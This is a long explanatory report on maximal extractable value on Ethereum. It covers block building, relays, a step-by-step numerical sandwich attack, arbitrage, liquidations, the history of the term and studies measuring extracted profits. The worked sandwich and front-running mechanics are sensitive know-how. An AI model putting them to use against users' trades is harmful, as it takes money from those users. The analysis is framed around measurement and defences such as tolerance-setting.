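# Maximal extractable value as a measure of what a privileged position is worth

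## What is extractable value, and how does control over order produce it?

Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit, beyond the ordinary fees and rewards, that someone can make by choosing which transactions a blockchain carries out and in what order. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, adding one batch of transactions, or block, at a time. Ethereum, the blockchain on which researchers have studied MEV most, also runs programs called smart contracts, which people have used to build lenders, lotteries and exchanges, where it matters a good deal who trades first.

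A privileged position is a role that gives someone control over the order of other people's requests, or an earlier view of them. Stockbrokers have long held such positions, and an AI agent that books, routes or buys on behalf of many clients would hold one too. Ethereum is unusual because its ledger is open, so outsiders can look up afterwards who traded ahead of whom, and often how much the person who went first made from it.

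### How a transaction reaches a block

Suppose a user wants to swap dollars for ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. The user's wallet software writes the order and signs it cryptographically, so nobody can change it without invalidating the signature. The wallet sends the order to a computer on the network, which passes it on to others. The order then joins the mempool, a pool of transactions that are waiting for a place in a block and that anyone can read.

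Searchers are traders, usually programs, that constantly read the public mempool for extractable value and submit transactions to capture it. A searcher can see the user's order but can't control its position in the block. So it bundles the order with its own trades in a fixed sequence, attaches a bid and sends the bundle to a builder. Builders are specialists who assemble whole blocks from these bundles, the public mempool and orders they receive privately. A builder sees everything in its own block and decides the sequence.

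The builder cannot publish the block. For each block, the protocol selects one of the network's validators, called the proposer, to publish it. Proposers could fill the block themselves, but most auction the space to builders through software called MEV-Boost. This division of labour is called proposer-builder separation. Ethereum handed block production to validators in September 2022. *SoK* (Mancino and Sevim, 2026), a history of research on MEV, cites a measurement that over 85% of blocks came from this auction within two months of the change.

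A proposer that sees a builder's block before committing to it can copy the profitable trades, but one that commits without seeing it may end up with nothing to publish. To prevent both problems, a relay holds the full block, checks it, and shows the proposer only the bid and the header, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the contents. The relay releases the rest of the block only after the proposer signs the header that comes with the best bid.

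At that point the proposer can read the block and might prefer to publish a more profitable one of its own. Its deposit deters it from doing so. Every validator must stake at least 32 ETH (and, since 2025, can stake up to 2,048 ETH, according to the staking company Everstake), and the protocol confiscates some or all of that stake if the validator breaks certain rules, a penalty called slashing. Ethereum's documentation page *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* lists signing two blocks for the same turn as one of those offences.

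Users can also bypass the mempool. The Defiant's *What is Maximal Extractable Value (MEV)?* describes Flashbots Protect, which sends a user's order straight to builders. Searchers who watch only the public pool never see the order, but the user has to trust the builders not to trade ahead of it or pass it on.

Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, may make relays unnecessary. Its main features, according to the Ethereum Foundation (2026), include a version of proposer-builder separation built into the protocol, which would not need a trusted go-between. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reported in late November that developers had set a date for one test network but not for the main network, so relays remain in use for now.

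### One sandwich, step by step

Most exchanges on Ethereum do not match buyers with sellers. They are automated market makers: a smart contract holds a pool of two currencies, and anyone can swap one for the other at a price that depends on how much of each the pool contains. The standard rule, from the exchange Uniswap, is the constant product,

x × y = k

where x and y are the two amounts and k is a number that a swap leaves unchanged, fees aside. When a trader puts one currency in, just enough of the other comes out to keep the product the same. A large order therefore moves the price against itself.

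Suppose a pool holds 2,000,000 USDC (a token worth one dollar) and 1,000 ETH, so k is 2 billion and the going price is 2,000 USDC per ETH. The victim spends 100,000 USDC. If nobody interferes, the pool's USDC rises to 2,100,000 and its ETH must fall to 2,000,000,000 / 2,100,000 = 952.381. The victim receives the difference, 47.619 ETH, at an average price of 2,100 USDC per ETH.

The victim may not receive that amount, because other trades may change the pool while the order waits. Traders therefore set a slippage tolerance, the largest shortfall they will accept, and the order fails if the shortfall exceeds it. Heimbach and Wattenhofer (2022) explain in *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory* that a tight tolerance makes orders fail on ordinary price movements, while a loose one leaves room for an attacker. Our victim sets a tolerance of 2% and so will accept as little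 as 0.98 × 47.619 = 46.667 ETH.

A searcher can read the direction, size and tolerance of this order in the mempool. It prepares a sandwich, a pair of trades placed just before and just after the victim's. The first trade buys ETH and pushes up the price that the victim pays; the second sells the ETH again at the higher price the victim leaves behind. The bigger the first purchase, the bigger the profit, up to the point where the victim's order cancels and the plan collapses. Lin, Li and Lai (2026), in *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?*, give the exact limit. With X for the pool's USDC, q for the victim's order, τ for the tolerance and a for the attacker's first purchase, the victim's order survives as long as

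(X + a)(X + a + q) ≤ X(X + q) / (1 − τ)

The right-hand side is 2,000,000 × 2,100,000 / 0.98, or about 4.2857 trillion, and solving the quadratic gives a = 20,800 USDC. The remaining values can be calculated from k.

1. The attacker puts in 20,800 USDC. The pool now holds 2,020,800 USDC and 989.707 ETH, and the attacker has 10.293 ETH.
2. The victim's 100,000 USDC goes in. The pool moves to 2,120,800 USDC and 943.040 ETH. The victim receives 46.667 ETH, the bare minimum, at an average price of 2,143 USDC.
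3. The attacker sells the 10.293 ETH. The ETH side rises to 953.333, the USDC side falls to 2,097,902, and the attacker collects 22,898 USDC.

The attacker gains 22,898 − 20,800 = 2,098 USDC. The victim loses 0.952 ETH, worth 2,096 USDC at the pool's closing price of about 2,201 USDC per ETH, which is almost the same as the attacker's gain.

Lin and colleagues also reduce the attacker's best gain to one line:

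gain = τq(X + q) / (X + τq)

When the tolerance is small and the order is small relative to the pool, this is close to τ × q, the tolerance times the size of the order. The victim chooses both, and so in effect sets how much can be extracted. The formula gives the following results for the same pool and order at other tolerances.

| Victim's tolerance | Least ETH the victim accepts | Attacker's first purchase (USDC) | Attacker's gain (USDC) |
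|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 47.381 | 5,141 | 525 |
| 1% | 47.143 | 10,321 | 1,049 |
| 2% | 46.667 | 20,800 | 2,098 |
| 5% | 45.238 | 53,224 | 5,237 |
| 50% | 23.810 | 848,707 | 51,220 |

As the tolerance nears 100%, the gain nears the victim's entire 100,000 USDC, though the attacker needs ever more capital to collect it.

Real pools charge fees, 0.3% on Uniswap, and the attacker pays them on both trades. In the example they would come to roughly 130 USDC, which hardly matters, but fees matter more when the victim's order is small. By Heimbach and Wattenhofer's profit formula, an order below about 6,000 USDC in this pool is not worth attacking at any tolerance, even before the network's own charges. The same algebra leads to their remedy, an algorithm that fits the tolerance to the trade and the pool. Exchange interfaces at the time suggested one fixed tolerance for every trade. In every test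 they ran, the algorithm cost traders less than Uniswap's default, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

### Other ways to profit from order

A sandwich combines front-running, which is trading ahead of an order one has seen, with back-running, which is trading immediately after it. Back-running alone is enough for arbitrage. Suppose nobody attacks the victim above, and ETH still costs 2,000 USDC everywhere else. The victim's purchase has left ETH overpriced in the pool. Someone can buy 47.619 ETH elsewhere for 95,238 USDC, sell it to the pool for 100,000 and keep 4,762, more than twice what the sandwich would have made. This takes nothing more from the victim, who accepted that price when placing the order, and it brings the pool back into line with the market. When both venues are on the blockchain, a single transaction can complete both trades or neither. Ethereum's documentation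 links to a case in which a searcher turned 1,000 ETH into 1,045 this way. When one venue is a centralised exchange, the trade is riskier and is called cross-venue arbitrage.

Liquidations similarly reward speed. On-chain lenders hold borrowers' collateral, and if its value falls too low relative to the loan, the contract lets anyone repay the lenders and collect a fee from the collateral. Only the first valid transaction earns the fee.

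Some bots copy other people's transactions rather than look for opportunities themselves. They watch the mempool for any transaction that makes money, copy its code, put in their own address, test the copy privately and submit it with a higher fee so that it displaces the original. In August 2020, Dan Robinson and Georgios Konstantopoulos of the investment firm Paradigm described trying to pull funds out of a faulty contract before a thief found it. The rescue failed because one of these bots copied their transaction.

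Suppression is the crudest form of front-running. The attacker floods blocks with transactions that use up the available computation, so a rival's transaction has to wait. Lecture slides from the University of Minnesota associate this with timed lotteries, where an attacker can win the pot by keeping other players out until the time limit. According to the slides, suppression was the dominant kind of front-running in 2018 and carried high risk and high reward, but attackers had moved on to other kinds by 2020.

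### Control of order, and early information

The searcher in the worked example had information but no control over order, so it had to buy its position. Miners, who produced Ethereum's blocks before validators did, mostly sorted transactions by the fee on offer, so searchers outbid one another in public without being sure where their transactions would land. Bundles later removed that guesswork, but a bundle keeps its sequence only if those who build and publish the block respect it. Heimbach and Wattenhofer therefore went too far in calling sandwiching through bundles virtually risk-free. In April 2023 a validator did not respect the sequence, and the sandwich bots lost a lot of money.

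By contrast, a proposer that signs a header blind makes the final choice of which block the network gets, but it cannot trade on contents it has not seen, so it takes its share of the value as a bid.

Lin and colleagues model attacks on a constant-product pool when the attacker knows the victim's trade direction and tolerance but has only a range for the order's size. The attacker's first purchase must leave the victim's order valid at every size in that range. Only the bottom of the range matters, because a given front-run hurts small orders most. The attacker's guaranteed profit is therefore the formula above with the smallest possible size in place of q, and knowing an upper limit on the size does not increase it. If the attack costs 200 USDC, then in our pool, at 2% tolerance, it is certain to be profitable once the attacker knows that the order exceeds about 9,950 USDC.

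The result concerns only guaranteed profit, and an attacker may accept a profit on average. As Lin and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker with good reason to expect large orders can still profit by sandwiching them blind. Hiding the direction of the trade is a stronger defence, since no first purchase chosen in advance front-runs both a buyer and a seller. But even perfect secrecy before the trade would not prevent the 4,762 USDC of arbitrage, because the arbitrageur needs only a place near the front of the queue once the trade has moved the price.

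Rollups, cheaper networks that settle their accounts on Ethereum, come close to a natural experiment because a single operator usually decides the order of transactions and there is no public mempool. Mancino and Sevim report that Torres and colleagues examined three large rollups over roughly three years, up to 2024, and found volumes of MEV comparable to Ethereum's but no traditional sandwiches. Outsiders could not see pending orders in time to sandwich them. The operators could, so the finding is also mild evidence that they chose not to.

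Information that several people share is worth little by itself. Lin and colleagues prove that when two or more equally informed, risk-neutral attackers bid for the right to place trades before and after the victim's, the whole expected profit goes to whoever sells that right. Real searchers differ in information and skill, and the sellers of block space do not collect all the profit, but the model shows how competition shifts profit from those who have information to those who control order.

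### From a Reddit post to a definition

On 12 August 2014, about a year before Ethereum launched, an algorithmic trader writing as pmcgoohan posted a warning on Reddit titled "Miners Frontrunning". It said that miners could see pending trades and place their own before and after them. *The History of MEV*, an online thread, quotes pmcgoohan calling the problem "fundamental to the way ethereum operates". Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin replied with a possible fix. By 2021, bots were exploiting the problem and the fix had not arrived. Writing for CoinDesk that year, pmcgoohan claimed to have been the first to predict the problem.

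In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) coined the term "miner extractable value" for what miners could take by rearranging transactions. They tracked arbitrage bots on Ethereum's exchanges as they bid against one another for early places in a block, sometimes raising their offers several times within seconds, and counted over $6 million in one simple class of trades. They worried about users' losses, and also that a miner might earn more by rewriting old blocks than by adding honest new ones. One block, for example, contained an arbitrage trade worth 101.6 ETH because of an error in an exchange's pricing formula, when the reward for producing a block was 3 ETH.

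Daian and colleagues give an example in which a token rises from $1 to $3 in a day while a million tokens, worth $1 million at the old price, change hands on an automated exchange. A miner who rewrites that day's transaction history to become the buyer in every trade makes $2 million. Renting enough computing power to rewrite 24 hours of Ethereum cost about $1.78 million in March 2019, so the profit from ordering trades could pay for an attack on the ledger itself.

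"Miner" later gave way to "maximal". The change was under way by 2021, when *Unity is Strength* (Obadia and colleagues, 2021) adopted the new word because the same value exists in systems that never had miners. In a submission to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Paradigm (2025) dated the change later, to the switch from miners to validators in 2022. The research group Flashbots, which did much to spread the term, says that MEV exists wherever some party is responsible for the order of transactions.

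A formal definition followed in 2021, from Babel and colleagues (2021), in *Clockwork Finance*. Mancino and Sevim give a compact version:

MEV(s₀, A) = max profit(s₀, σ), over all σ in Σ(A)

Here s₀ is the state of the ledger at the start, A is the set of pending actions, and Σ(A) contains every ordering of every subset of A, since the party in control may leave actions out. MEV is the most that this party could gain by choosing which pending actions to carry out and in what order. A must also include the controller's own trades, or MEV would not count the gain from a sandwich. Babel and colleagues state that a miner can add any transaction it is able to create itself, and can reorder or omit other people's, but cannot alter them, because their owners have signed them.

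In the worked example, let A contain the attacker's purchase, the victim's order and the attacker's sale. Changing only the order of these three transactions changes the attacker's gain. In the order listed, the attacker gains 2,098 USDC. If the victim goes first or last, the attacker's two trades cancel out and the gain is zero. If the attacker already owns some ETH and the sale comes first and the purchase last, the attacker loses about 2,120 USDC, and the victim receives 48.58 ETH, more than if nobody had interfered.

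The definition considers the ledger at only one moment, so it misses what a miner could gain by waiting. Babel and colleagues give the example of a miner who could collect 1 ETH now or 10 ETH after someone else's transaction arrives. The definition also counts only the attacker's gain. *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions* (2026) instead measures what victims can lose, to include attackers who do damage without profiting. The two figures are nearly equal in a sandwich attack but can differ widely in an act of sabotage.

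A maximum over all orderings is also a theoretical quantity, because a real block has too many possible orderings to try and people keep devising new trades to insert. In May 2021 Flashbots therefore distinguished realised extractable value, the amount someone actually took, from the potential value in the definition. Realised value cannot exceed the potential, and usually falls short of it because of competition, delay, failed transactions and costs. An attacker who opened the sandwich above with 10,000 USDC instead of 20,800 would realise 1,017 USDC of a potential 2,098. Passing most of that on to a builder or proposer would change who holds the money, but not how much was extracted from the victim's order. Researchers find realised trades on the ledger, so their measurements give a lower bound on the potential value.

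## How is extractable value measured, and what do the totals show?

Researchers measure the value of the privileged position in three ways. Most add up the traders' profits recorded on the ledger. A few compute what the best possible ordering would have earned. A third method is to look at what builders pay for their place in the queue. These methods measure different things, and a single small trade shows how much their results can differ.

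On 10 May 2025, a searcher sandwiched someone's 0.83 ETH purchase of an obscure token called RATO. Mizrach and Yoshida (2025) describe the attack in *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering*, using data from the analytics firm EigenPhi. The victim received 157 million RATO instead of 167 million, a loss of roughly $120. The searcher's two trades brought in $128, but $124 of that went on fees, mostly to the builder, leaving a net gain of $4.32. Most of the difference between the victim's loss and the searcher's net gain was the price of the position. Published totals often mix these three amounts.

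### Reading profits off the ledger

The ledger records every trade but not the reason for it, so researchers write rules for identifying sandwiches and arbitrages, run them over past blocks and add up the profits from everything that matches.

Daian and colleagues counted only single transactions that made several trades and made a net gain in every token involved, so they didn't have to guess at anyone's intentions. They also covered only some of the exchanges. Their $6 million total is therefore a lower bound, and probably far below the true amount.

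Torres, Camino and State (2021), in *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest*, looked for front-running instead. In Ethereum's first 11.3 million blocks, from July 2015 to November 2020, they found 199,725 attacks, nearly all sandwiches, that earned $18.41 million after fees. They counted a sandwich only if the attacker's purchase and sale fell in the same block and matched in size to within 1%, and the purchase carried a higher fee than the victim's order. They checked a random sample by hand and found no false positives, but such strict rules miss some attacks, so this total is also a lower bound.

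*Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* (Qin, Zhou and Gervais, 2021; conference version 2022) reports a total of $540.54 million for the 32 months from December 2018 to August 2021. Of this, $277.02 million came from arbitrage, $174.34 million from sandwiches and $89.18 million from liquidations.

That is about 29 times the total of Torres and colleagues, but much of the gap comes from differences in what the two studies counted and the periods they covered. Torres and colleagues did not count arbitrage or liquidations. For sandwiches alone, Qin and colleagues found $174 million, against about $13 million for Torres and colleagues. They found 3.8 times as many sandwiches, and the average one earned 3.6 times as much ($232 against $65). The period Qin and colleagues studied includes the first seven months of 2021, when trading on Ethereum was booming and ETH cost far more than in the years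 before.

The detection rules differ as well. Qin and colleagues let the attacker's purchase and sale differ by up to 10% and, unlike Torres and colleagues, did not require the attacker to offer a higher fee than the victim. By 2021 many searchers were sending their sandwiches privately to miners, with an official fee of zero. These made up 32% of the sandwiches that Qin and colleagues found and earned 46% of the profit. Torres and colleagues' rule would have missed all of them. This had little effect on their own study, which ended before the practice became common, but the same rule applied to later blocks would have shown a decline in sandwiching when much of it had only become private.

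Chi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Remeasuring the Arbitrage and Sandwich Attacks of Maximal Extractable Value in Ethereum*, compared their detector with two public datasets over the same blocks. Earlier rules for arbitrage typically required the swaps to form a loop in chronological order, with each swap spending no more than the last one had produced. Real arbitrages can break both conditions, for instance when a trader borrows tokens at the start and repays them at the end. Chi and colleagues instead looked for any loop of swaps and then checked whether the trader had made a profit. They found 3.91 million arbitrages, 16% more than the 3.36 million in the older dataset. Most of the additional arbitrages were on exchanges whose record format the older method did not recognise.

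The two counts of sandwiches differed by only about 1%, though each included tens of thousands of cases that the other lacked. Chi and colleagues inspected 100 of the sandwiches that only the older dataset listed. They judged that 57 were not sandwiches and 24 were failed attempts that lost money, and they could not classify the remaining 19.

They estimate that their method misses about 2.4% of cases of either kind. This is probably an underestimate, because they could check the method only against other detectors, and a trade that every detector misses does not show up as an error. Still, disagreements of 1% or 16% are small compared with a factor of 29, so the choice of what to count, and when, affects the totals much more than the detector's accuracy does.

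Chi and colleagues are also usually cited for a total of about $675 million before September 2022. They give the figure in their abstract as background, with no derivation, and their own results are mainly counts of trades and comparisons of typical profits. Its origin is therefore best treated as unknown, although Mancino and Sevim credit it to Chi and colleagues' improved method.

### Fees, failed bids and exchange rates

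Researchers who agree on every trade can still report different totals, depending on how they count fees. Flashbots, which ran a public dashboard of extracted value, gives the example of an arbitrage worth 16.7 ETH. The winning searcher paid 12 ETH in fees and kept 4.7 ETH, while a losing bidder paid 1.18 ETH for a failed transaction. Torres and colleagues count net profit, which here is 4.7 ETH. Flashbots adds both the winner's and the loser's fees, for a total of 17.88 ETH. The larger number better reflects what the opportunity was worth to everyone who profited from it, including the miner, but is a worse guide to what anybody lost to the winner's trade, since the failed bid was the loser's own expense.

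The exchange rate can matter even more. Flashbots' *Quantifying MEV* gave the first total from the Flashbots dashboard as at least $314 million since January 2020, or about 540,000 ETH. At the average price in October 2024, $2,520, the same ETH would be worth $1.36 billion. Totals in ETH are easier to compare across years, although much of the profit was in other tokens.

The dashboard also had gaps. Its first version counted some sandwiches as arbitrage, and the next version left sandwich profits out. It has never included cross-venue arbitrage, because centralised exchanges do not publish their half of the trade. In *MEV across crypto in 2021*, Robert Miller of Flashbots tried to fill some of these gaps for that year. Miller started with $475 million from the dashboard and added a community estimate of $380 million for sandwiches and about $150 million for everything else, which was made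 up of three round numbers with question marks after them. That makes $900 million to $1 billion for Ethereum in 2021. The dashboard and sandwich figures may overlap, since the dashboard still counts one leg of a sandwich if that leg is itself an arbitrage. But if Miller is even roughly right, $675 million cannot be the full total for all the years before September 2022.

A broader rule also finds more. Piet, Fairoze and Weaver (2022), in *Extracting Godl [sic] from the Salt Mines*, searched for any loop of token transfers that left somebody better off, even across several transactions. They found over $6 million in 12 days, about as much as Daian and colleagues found in their whole study.

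| Source | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daian and colleagues | 2017 to early 2019 | Arbitrage that gains in every token | Over $6 million |
| Torres and colleagues | July 2015 to November 2020 | Front-running, after fees | $18.41 million |
| Qin and colleagues | December 2018 to August 2021 | Arbitrage, sandwiches, liquidations | $540.54 million |
| Piet and colleagues | 12 days | Any profitable loop of transfers | Over $6 million |
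| Miller | 2021 | Dashboard total plus estimates for what it omits | $900 million to $1 billion |

### What the best ordering would have earned

Researchers can't try every possible ordering of a full block, so they pick one strategy and calculate how much a perfect attacker would have made with it.

Zhou and colleagues put the optimum for sandwich attacks on the first version of Uniswap at 98.15 ETH over a million blocks. Qin and colleagues found that attackers actually took 62.13 ETH in those blocks, or 63% of the optimum. This comparison covers one strategy on one exchange, and the optimum assumes that the attacker wins every contest for position. Still, it suggests that totals measured from the ledger can fall well short of the potential value and still give a rough idea of it.

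Qin and colleagues also tested the copying bots' method on 883 million past transactions. Copying would have been profitable in 188,365 cases, for a total of 57,037 ETH ($35.37 million). Over 41,529 ETH of that came from just three transactions, which seem to have exploited a faulty contract, so the total is of little use for estimating profit on an ordinary day.

A calculation like this also assumes that the attacker could see each transaction in time, and the ledger does not record who saw what. When Qin and colleagues ran their algorithm live for a week, without sending any transactions, they found 166 opportunities. The ledger for that week contained 576 that had apparently been public. An attacker with worse network connections has a less valuable position, even if the best possible ordering is worth the same.

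### A price every 12 seconds

A new Ethereum block is due every 12 seconds, and builders bid for most of them through MEV-Boost. Builders therefore compete in several thousand auctions a day for control over the order of transactions. The winner usually pays the proposer in the block's last transaction, so the price is public. Because builders bid based on what the position is worth to them, these payments give a measure of its value without anyone having to decide which trades were attacks.

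After Ethereum dropped mining, Flashbots switched to measuring extractable value by the change in the proposer's balance from before each block to after it. Flashbots' *Will the real MEV please stand up?* explains that its older software covered only nine protocols and could not detect cross-venue trades. The new method includes money from strategies that nobody has written a rule for.

Measuring extractable value by the proposer's receipts also introduces errors. The receipts include ordinary tips paid for prompt processing of transactions. When a reader pointed this out, the reply under the Flashbots post was that the figure was only a rough estimate. The receipts also omit money that searchers and builders keep. A builder only has to outbid the next-best builder, so if it has orders that no rival can see, it can win with a bid well below what the block is worth. Mizrach and Yoshida found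 that two builders make nearly 80% of all blocks, so this shortfall may be large.

MEV-Boost had paid proposers over 100,000 ETH, then worth $162 million, by February 2023, about five months after it started, according to The Block's *More than 100,000 ETH has gone through MEV-Boost since The Merge* (2023). Flashbots put the total at 220,000 ETH by the middle of that year. The payments that Mizrach and Yoshida list for the ten leading builders from January 2024 to April 2025 add up to about 232,000 ETH. These totals average roughly 680 ETH a day in the first five months, 850 in the next five and 520 in the later period.

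### Early sight by monthly subscription

A MEV-Boost bid buys control over the order of transactions, while traders on Solana, a rival blockchain, are reportedly buying only an early look at them. Solana has no public mempool, and most transactions go straight to the validator that will produce the next block. In principle, only this validator sees them before they execute.

In September 2026 Andrei Vacariu of Corvus Labs published an investigation on X alleging that validators sell this view. Wise (2026) reports the allegations in *Quants are paying $4,000 a month to front-run Solana trades*, an article for the news site Protos. According to Vacariu, validators accept payments starting at 10 SOL (about $1,000) a month to pass on the orders they receive, and the staking company Everstake sells the resulting feed to traders for $4,000 a month. Vacariu traced payments from a shared wallet to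 several validator companies. One allegedly received more than 950 SOL between July and mid-September, about $95,000 at the article's exchange rate.

Anyone can check the transfers on the public ledger, but the claim about their purpose is Vacariu's interpretation. Everstake replied that it filters its feed to prevent such abuse and does not encourage front-running or sandwiching. It does openly sell speed to traders. Everstake's *Solana · the unfun parts* calls the product range a "Solana MEV stack", and Everstake lists "large MEV operators" among the customers for one of its feeds. However, that feed carries pieces of blocks as validators produce or relay them, not orders still waiting to execute.

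Blockworks' *Solana should reintroduce a public mempool, researcher says* reports that after the company Jito Labs closed a public mempool it ran for Solana, some validators set up private ones and the sandwiching continued.

If the prices are right, they are useful because they separate the value of information from the value of control. But $4,000 is a list price, and it does not give the value of the feed without the number of subscribers. A subscriber presumably expects to earn more than the fee, and may earn much more, though the feed is worth less to each trader when many competitors share it. The payments to validators would also show how little money it takes to get some of them to give up their users' privacy.

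### What users would pay to keep their place

Mizrach and Yoshida start from the user's side, comparing the order in which transactions reached the mempool in October 2024 with their order in the finished blocks. Arrival time predicted almost nothing about a transaction's place in the block. Trades to and from exchanges moved up in the order, and the opening trade of a sandwich was about 76 percentage points more likely than an otherwise similar transaction to land in the first quarter of the block.

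They then estimated how much a higher fee improves a transaction's chance of landing in that first quarter, and scaled this up to a guaranteed place, which gave $0.39 per transaction. Multiplying by the month's 35.8 million transactions gives $13.64 million, the source of their claim that users would pay nearly $14 million a month for early placement.

There are several reasons not to rely on this number. Only a quarter of transactions can be in the first quarter of a block, so users could not all buy a place there at any price. Many would not want to, because the order makes no difference to a simple payment. The estimate also varies widely, from $67,000 on one day of the month to $2.35 million on another. A third day had to be left out because higher fees that day seemed to make early placement less likely.

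Mizrach and Yoshida may also have made a mistake in the units. Ethereum measures computation in units of gas, and users offer a price per unit. Mizrach and Yoshida use this price in their model but appear to convert the result into dollars as if it were a quantity of gas. They calculate that one extra percentage point of probability cost a third of a cent on 1 October. A plain transfer uses 21,000 units of gas, so if their result is really a price increase of 53 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ETH), the cost could be as much as $2.89.

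Their data contain a firmer number for the same month, the fees searchers actually paid. These averaged $62.70 for the closing trades of 125,829 sandwiches, or $7.89 million in total. Searchers would hardly have paid that much month after month unless their victims were losing at least as much.

### The best figure for 2025 and 2026

The auction payments are the best guide to extractable value in recent years. Mizrach and Yoshida list payments of 232,000 ETH for the 15 months to April 2025, or about 190,000 ETH a year, worth $470 million at their price of $2,500 per ETH. The *Flashbots* page on DefiLlama, a crypto data aggregator, showed fees running at $301 million a year in mid-2025 but did not define them. Builders were probably paying Ethereum's proposers $300 million to $500 million a year in 2024 and the first half of 2025.

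That estimate is good to within about a factor of two. Mizrach and Yoshida also report an average payment of 0.1554 ETH per block for October 2024, nearly twice what their 15-month totals imply, without explaining the difference. It may just have been a busy month, as the payments are very uneven. The range includes ordinary tips but leaves out other blockchains and everything that searchers and builders keep. It is an estimate of the price of the position, so it should not be quoted as users' losses, especially as much of the money comes from arbitrage.

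Applying the same range to 2026 is an extrapolation. A proper total is possible because the relays are still running and the payments are still public, but whoever publishes it would have to give the dates covered, the exchange rate and whether it includes ordinary tips. Annual totals on the blogs of companies that sell MEV protection often omit all three, and deserve little weight until someone can trace them to a dataset.

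## How much is earned from price gaps between exchanges?

*Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) estimates that nineteen searchers extracted about $233.8 million from cross-venue arbitrage on Ethereum between August 2023 and March 2025. Only the on-chain half of each trade is public, so Wu and colleagues inferred the other half from prices.

### Why an on-chain price goes stale

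The price in an automated market maker's pool changes only when somebody trades there, and trades execute only when a new block arrives, about every 12 seconds. Binance, a large centralised exchange, handles dozens of ETH trades every second, so pool prices follow Binance's. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian et al., 2026) studied trading from June to August 2026 and found that one large Uniswap pool's price reflected 96% of a Binance price move within a minute, while the pool's own moves barely predicted Binance's.

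Prices usually move little (the average move over 12 seconds was under 0.02%), but they sometimes jump. *Where Does MEV Really Come From?* (Ladóczki, Rásonyi and Tapolcai, 2026) gives the example of 9 December 2024, when ETH rose from $3,542 to $3,640 within one second. After a jump like that, the price of ETH in a pool stays the same until the next block, and whoever trades first in that block can buy ETH below the market price.

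Suppose the pool from the sandwich example, with 2,000,000 USDC and 1,000 ETH, still quotes 2,000 USDC per ETH when the price on Binance rises 1% to 2,020. The pool charges a 0.3% fee. An arbitrage would then go like this.

1. A searcher notices the gap and works out how much to buy. The best amount is 3.467 ETH for 6,979 USDC, because any more would cost over 2,020 per ETH with the fee. The ETH would fetch 7,003 USDC on Binance, so there are 24 USDC to be made.
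2. The searcher sends its purchase privately to builders and offers one of them, say, half of the expected gain for a place ahead of any rival.
3. The purchase executes and lifts the pool's price to 2,013.94. With the fee, the next buyer would pay 2,020, so a second searcher with the same idea finds nothing left.
4. As soon as the searcher sees that its purchase went through, it sells the 3.467 ETH on Binance. At the lowest fee rate, this costs about 1 USDC.

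Between the last two steps, the searcher holds ETH it does not want. A fall of just over 3 USDC in the price of ETH would wipe out the profit left after it pays the builder and Binance.

A searcher could instead send both orders at once, but the on-chain purchase might fail after the sale on Binance goes through, and the searcher would then have to buy the ETH back at the new price. In *Second Thoughts*, Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026) simulated a cautious trader who faces this risk and whose on-chain orders succeed 35% of the time. The trader made 535% more trades when they could trade every second instead of every 12 seconds. If real searchers are similarly cautious, they pass up many gaps that look profitable, and the realised value falls well short of the potential value.

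### A benchmark for the loss

The searcher's gain comes from the pool's liquidity providers, who deposit the tokens and collect the trading fees. Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues measure this loss in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (2022) by comparing the pool with an imaginary portfolio that always holds the same amount of ETH but makes every trade at the centralised exchange's price. The pool falls steadily behind this portfolio. The shortfall, which they call loss-versus-rebalancing, equals the arbitrageurs' profit in a market without fees.

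When the outside price moves, arbitrageurs buy from the pool at an average price about halfway between the old one and the new one. They therefore gain half the price change on each ETH. Without the fee, a searcher in the example would buy 4.963 ETH after the 20 USDC rise and make about 50 USDC. If the price moved twice as far, the searcher would buy about twice as much ETH and gain twice as much on each, so its profit would be four times as large. For a constant-product pool, this leads to

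daily loss / value of the pool = σ² / 8

where σ is the daily volatility, roughly the size of a typical day's price change. Milionis and colleagues give the example of 5% volatility, which costs the pool 0.05² / 8 = 0.03125% of its value a day. The pool above is worth 4,000,000 USDC, so it would lose 1,250 USDC a day. At 2.5% volatility it would lose 312.50, and at 10% it would lose 5,000. Profits from this trade therefore cluster on volatile days.

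The formula leaves out fees and assumes that prices move in many tiny steps. Ladóczki and colleagues compared such models with data from an $86 million Uniswap pool in September 2025. The simple formula gives a loss of about $4,700 a day at their estimated volatility of 2.1% a day. A version that appears to include fees gives only $48 a day, because small price moves no longer cover the fee. Ladóczki and colleagues estimate that the value actually extracted was about $2,030 a day, based on what traders paid for their place in the block. Their own model, which adds sudden price jumps, gives $1,454 a day.

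So the formula is useful for showing how the value of the position changes with volatility, but it is a poor guide to the amount in dollars. Even the $2,030 is rough, because it counts what traders using any strategy paid for position and scales this up to cover bundles.

### How to find half a trade

Wu and colleagues started with on-chain trades that looked like one half of an arbitrage. A transaction qualified if it bypassed the public mempool, contained the block's first swap in a given direction in at least one pool, and had the net effect of exchanging one token for another when a major centralised exchange listed both. They removed sandwiches, liquidations, arbitrages completed entirely on-chain, and anything that went through contracts serving ordinary users. Earlier studies had accepted only transactions with a single swap, but Wu and colleagues also allowed several because some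 searchers split a purchase across pools. They identified 8.72 million transactions.

To estimate the profit, they also needed to know when each searcher sold on the centralised exchange. They assumed that searchers wait for the on-chain trade to go through and then hedge quickly. For every trade, they calculated what the searcher would have made by closing its position at Binance's price at each half-second, from one second before the block's scheduled time to ten seconds after it. They took the median across each searcher's trades at each of these times and looked for the peak. A searcher's own selling pushes the price against it, so its return should start to fall about when it begins to hedge. For the two largest searchers, SCP and Wintermute, the peak came 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the scheduled time, respectively.

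The return also fell faster after the peak for searchers who dealt in thinly traded tokens, where a sale moves the price more. This is consistent with their own hedging causing the fall. Four searchers had no clear peak, perhaps because they held their tokens for longer. Wu and colleagues excluded them, along with trades that could not have covered even the basic network fee at any point in those 11 seconds.

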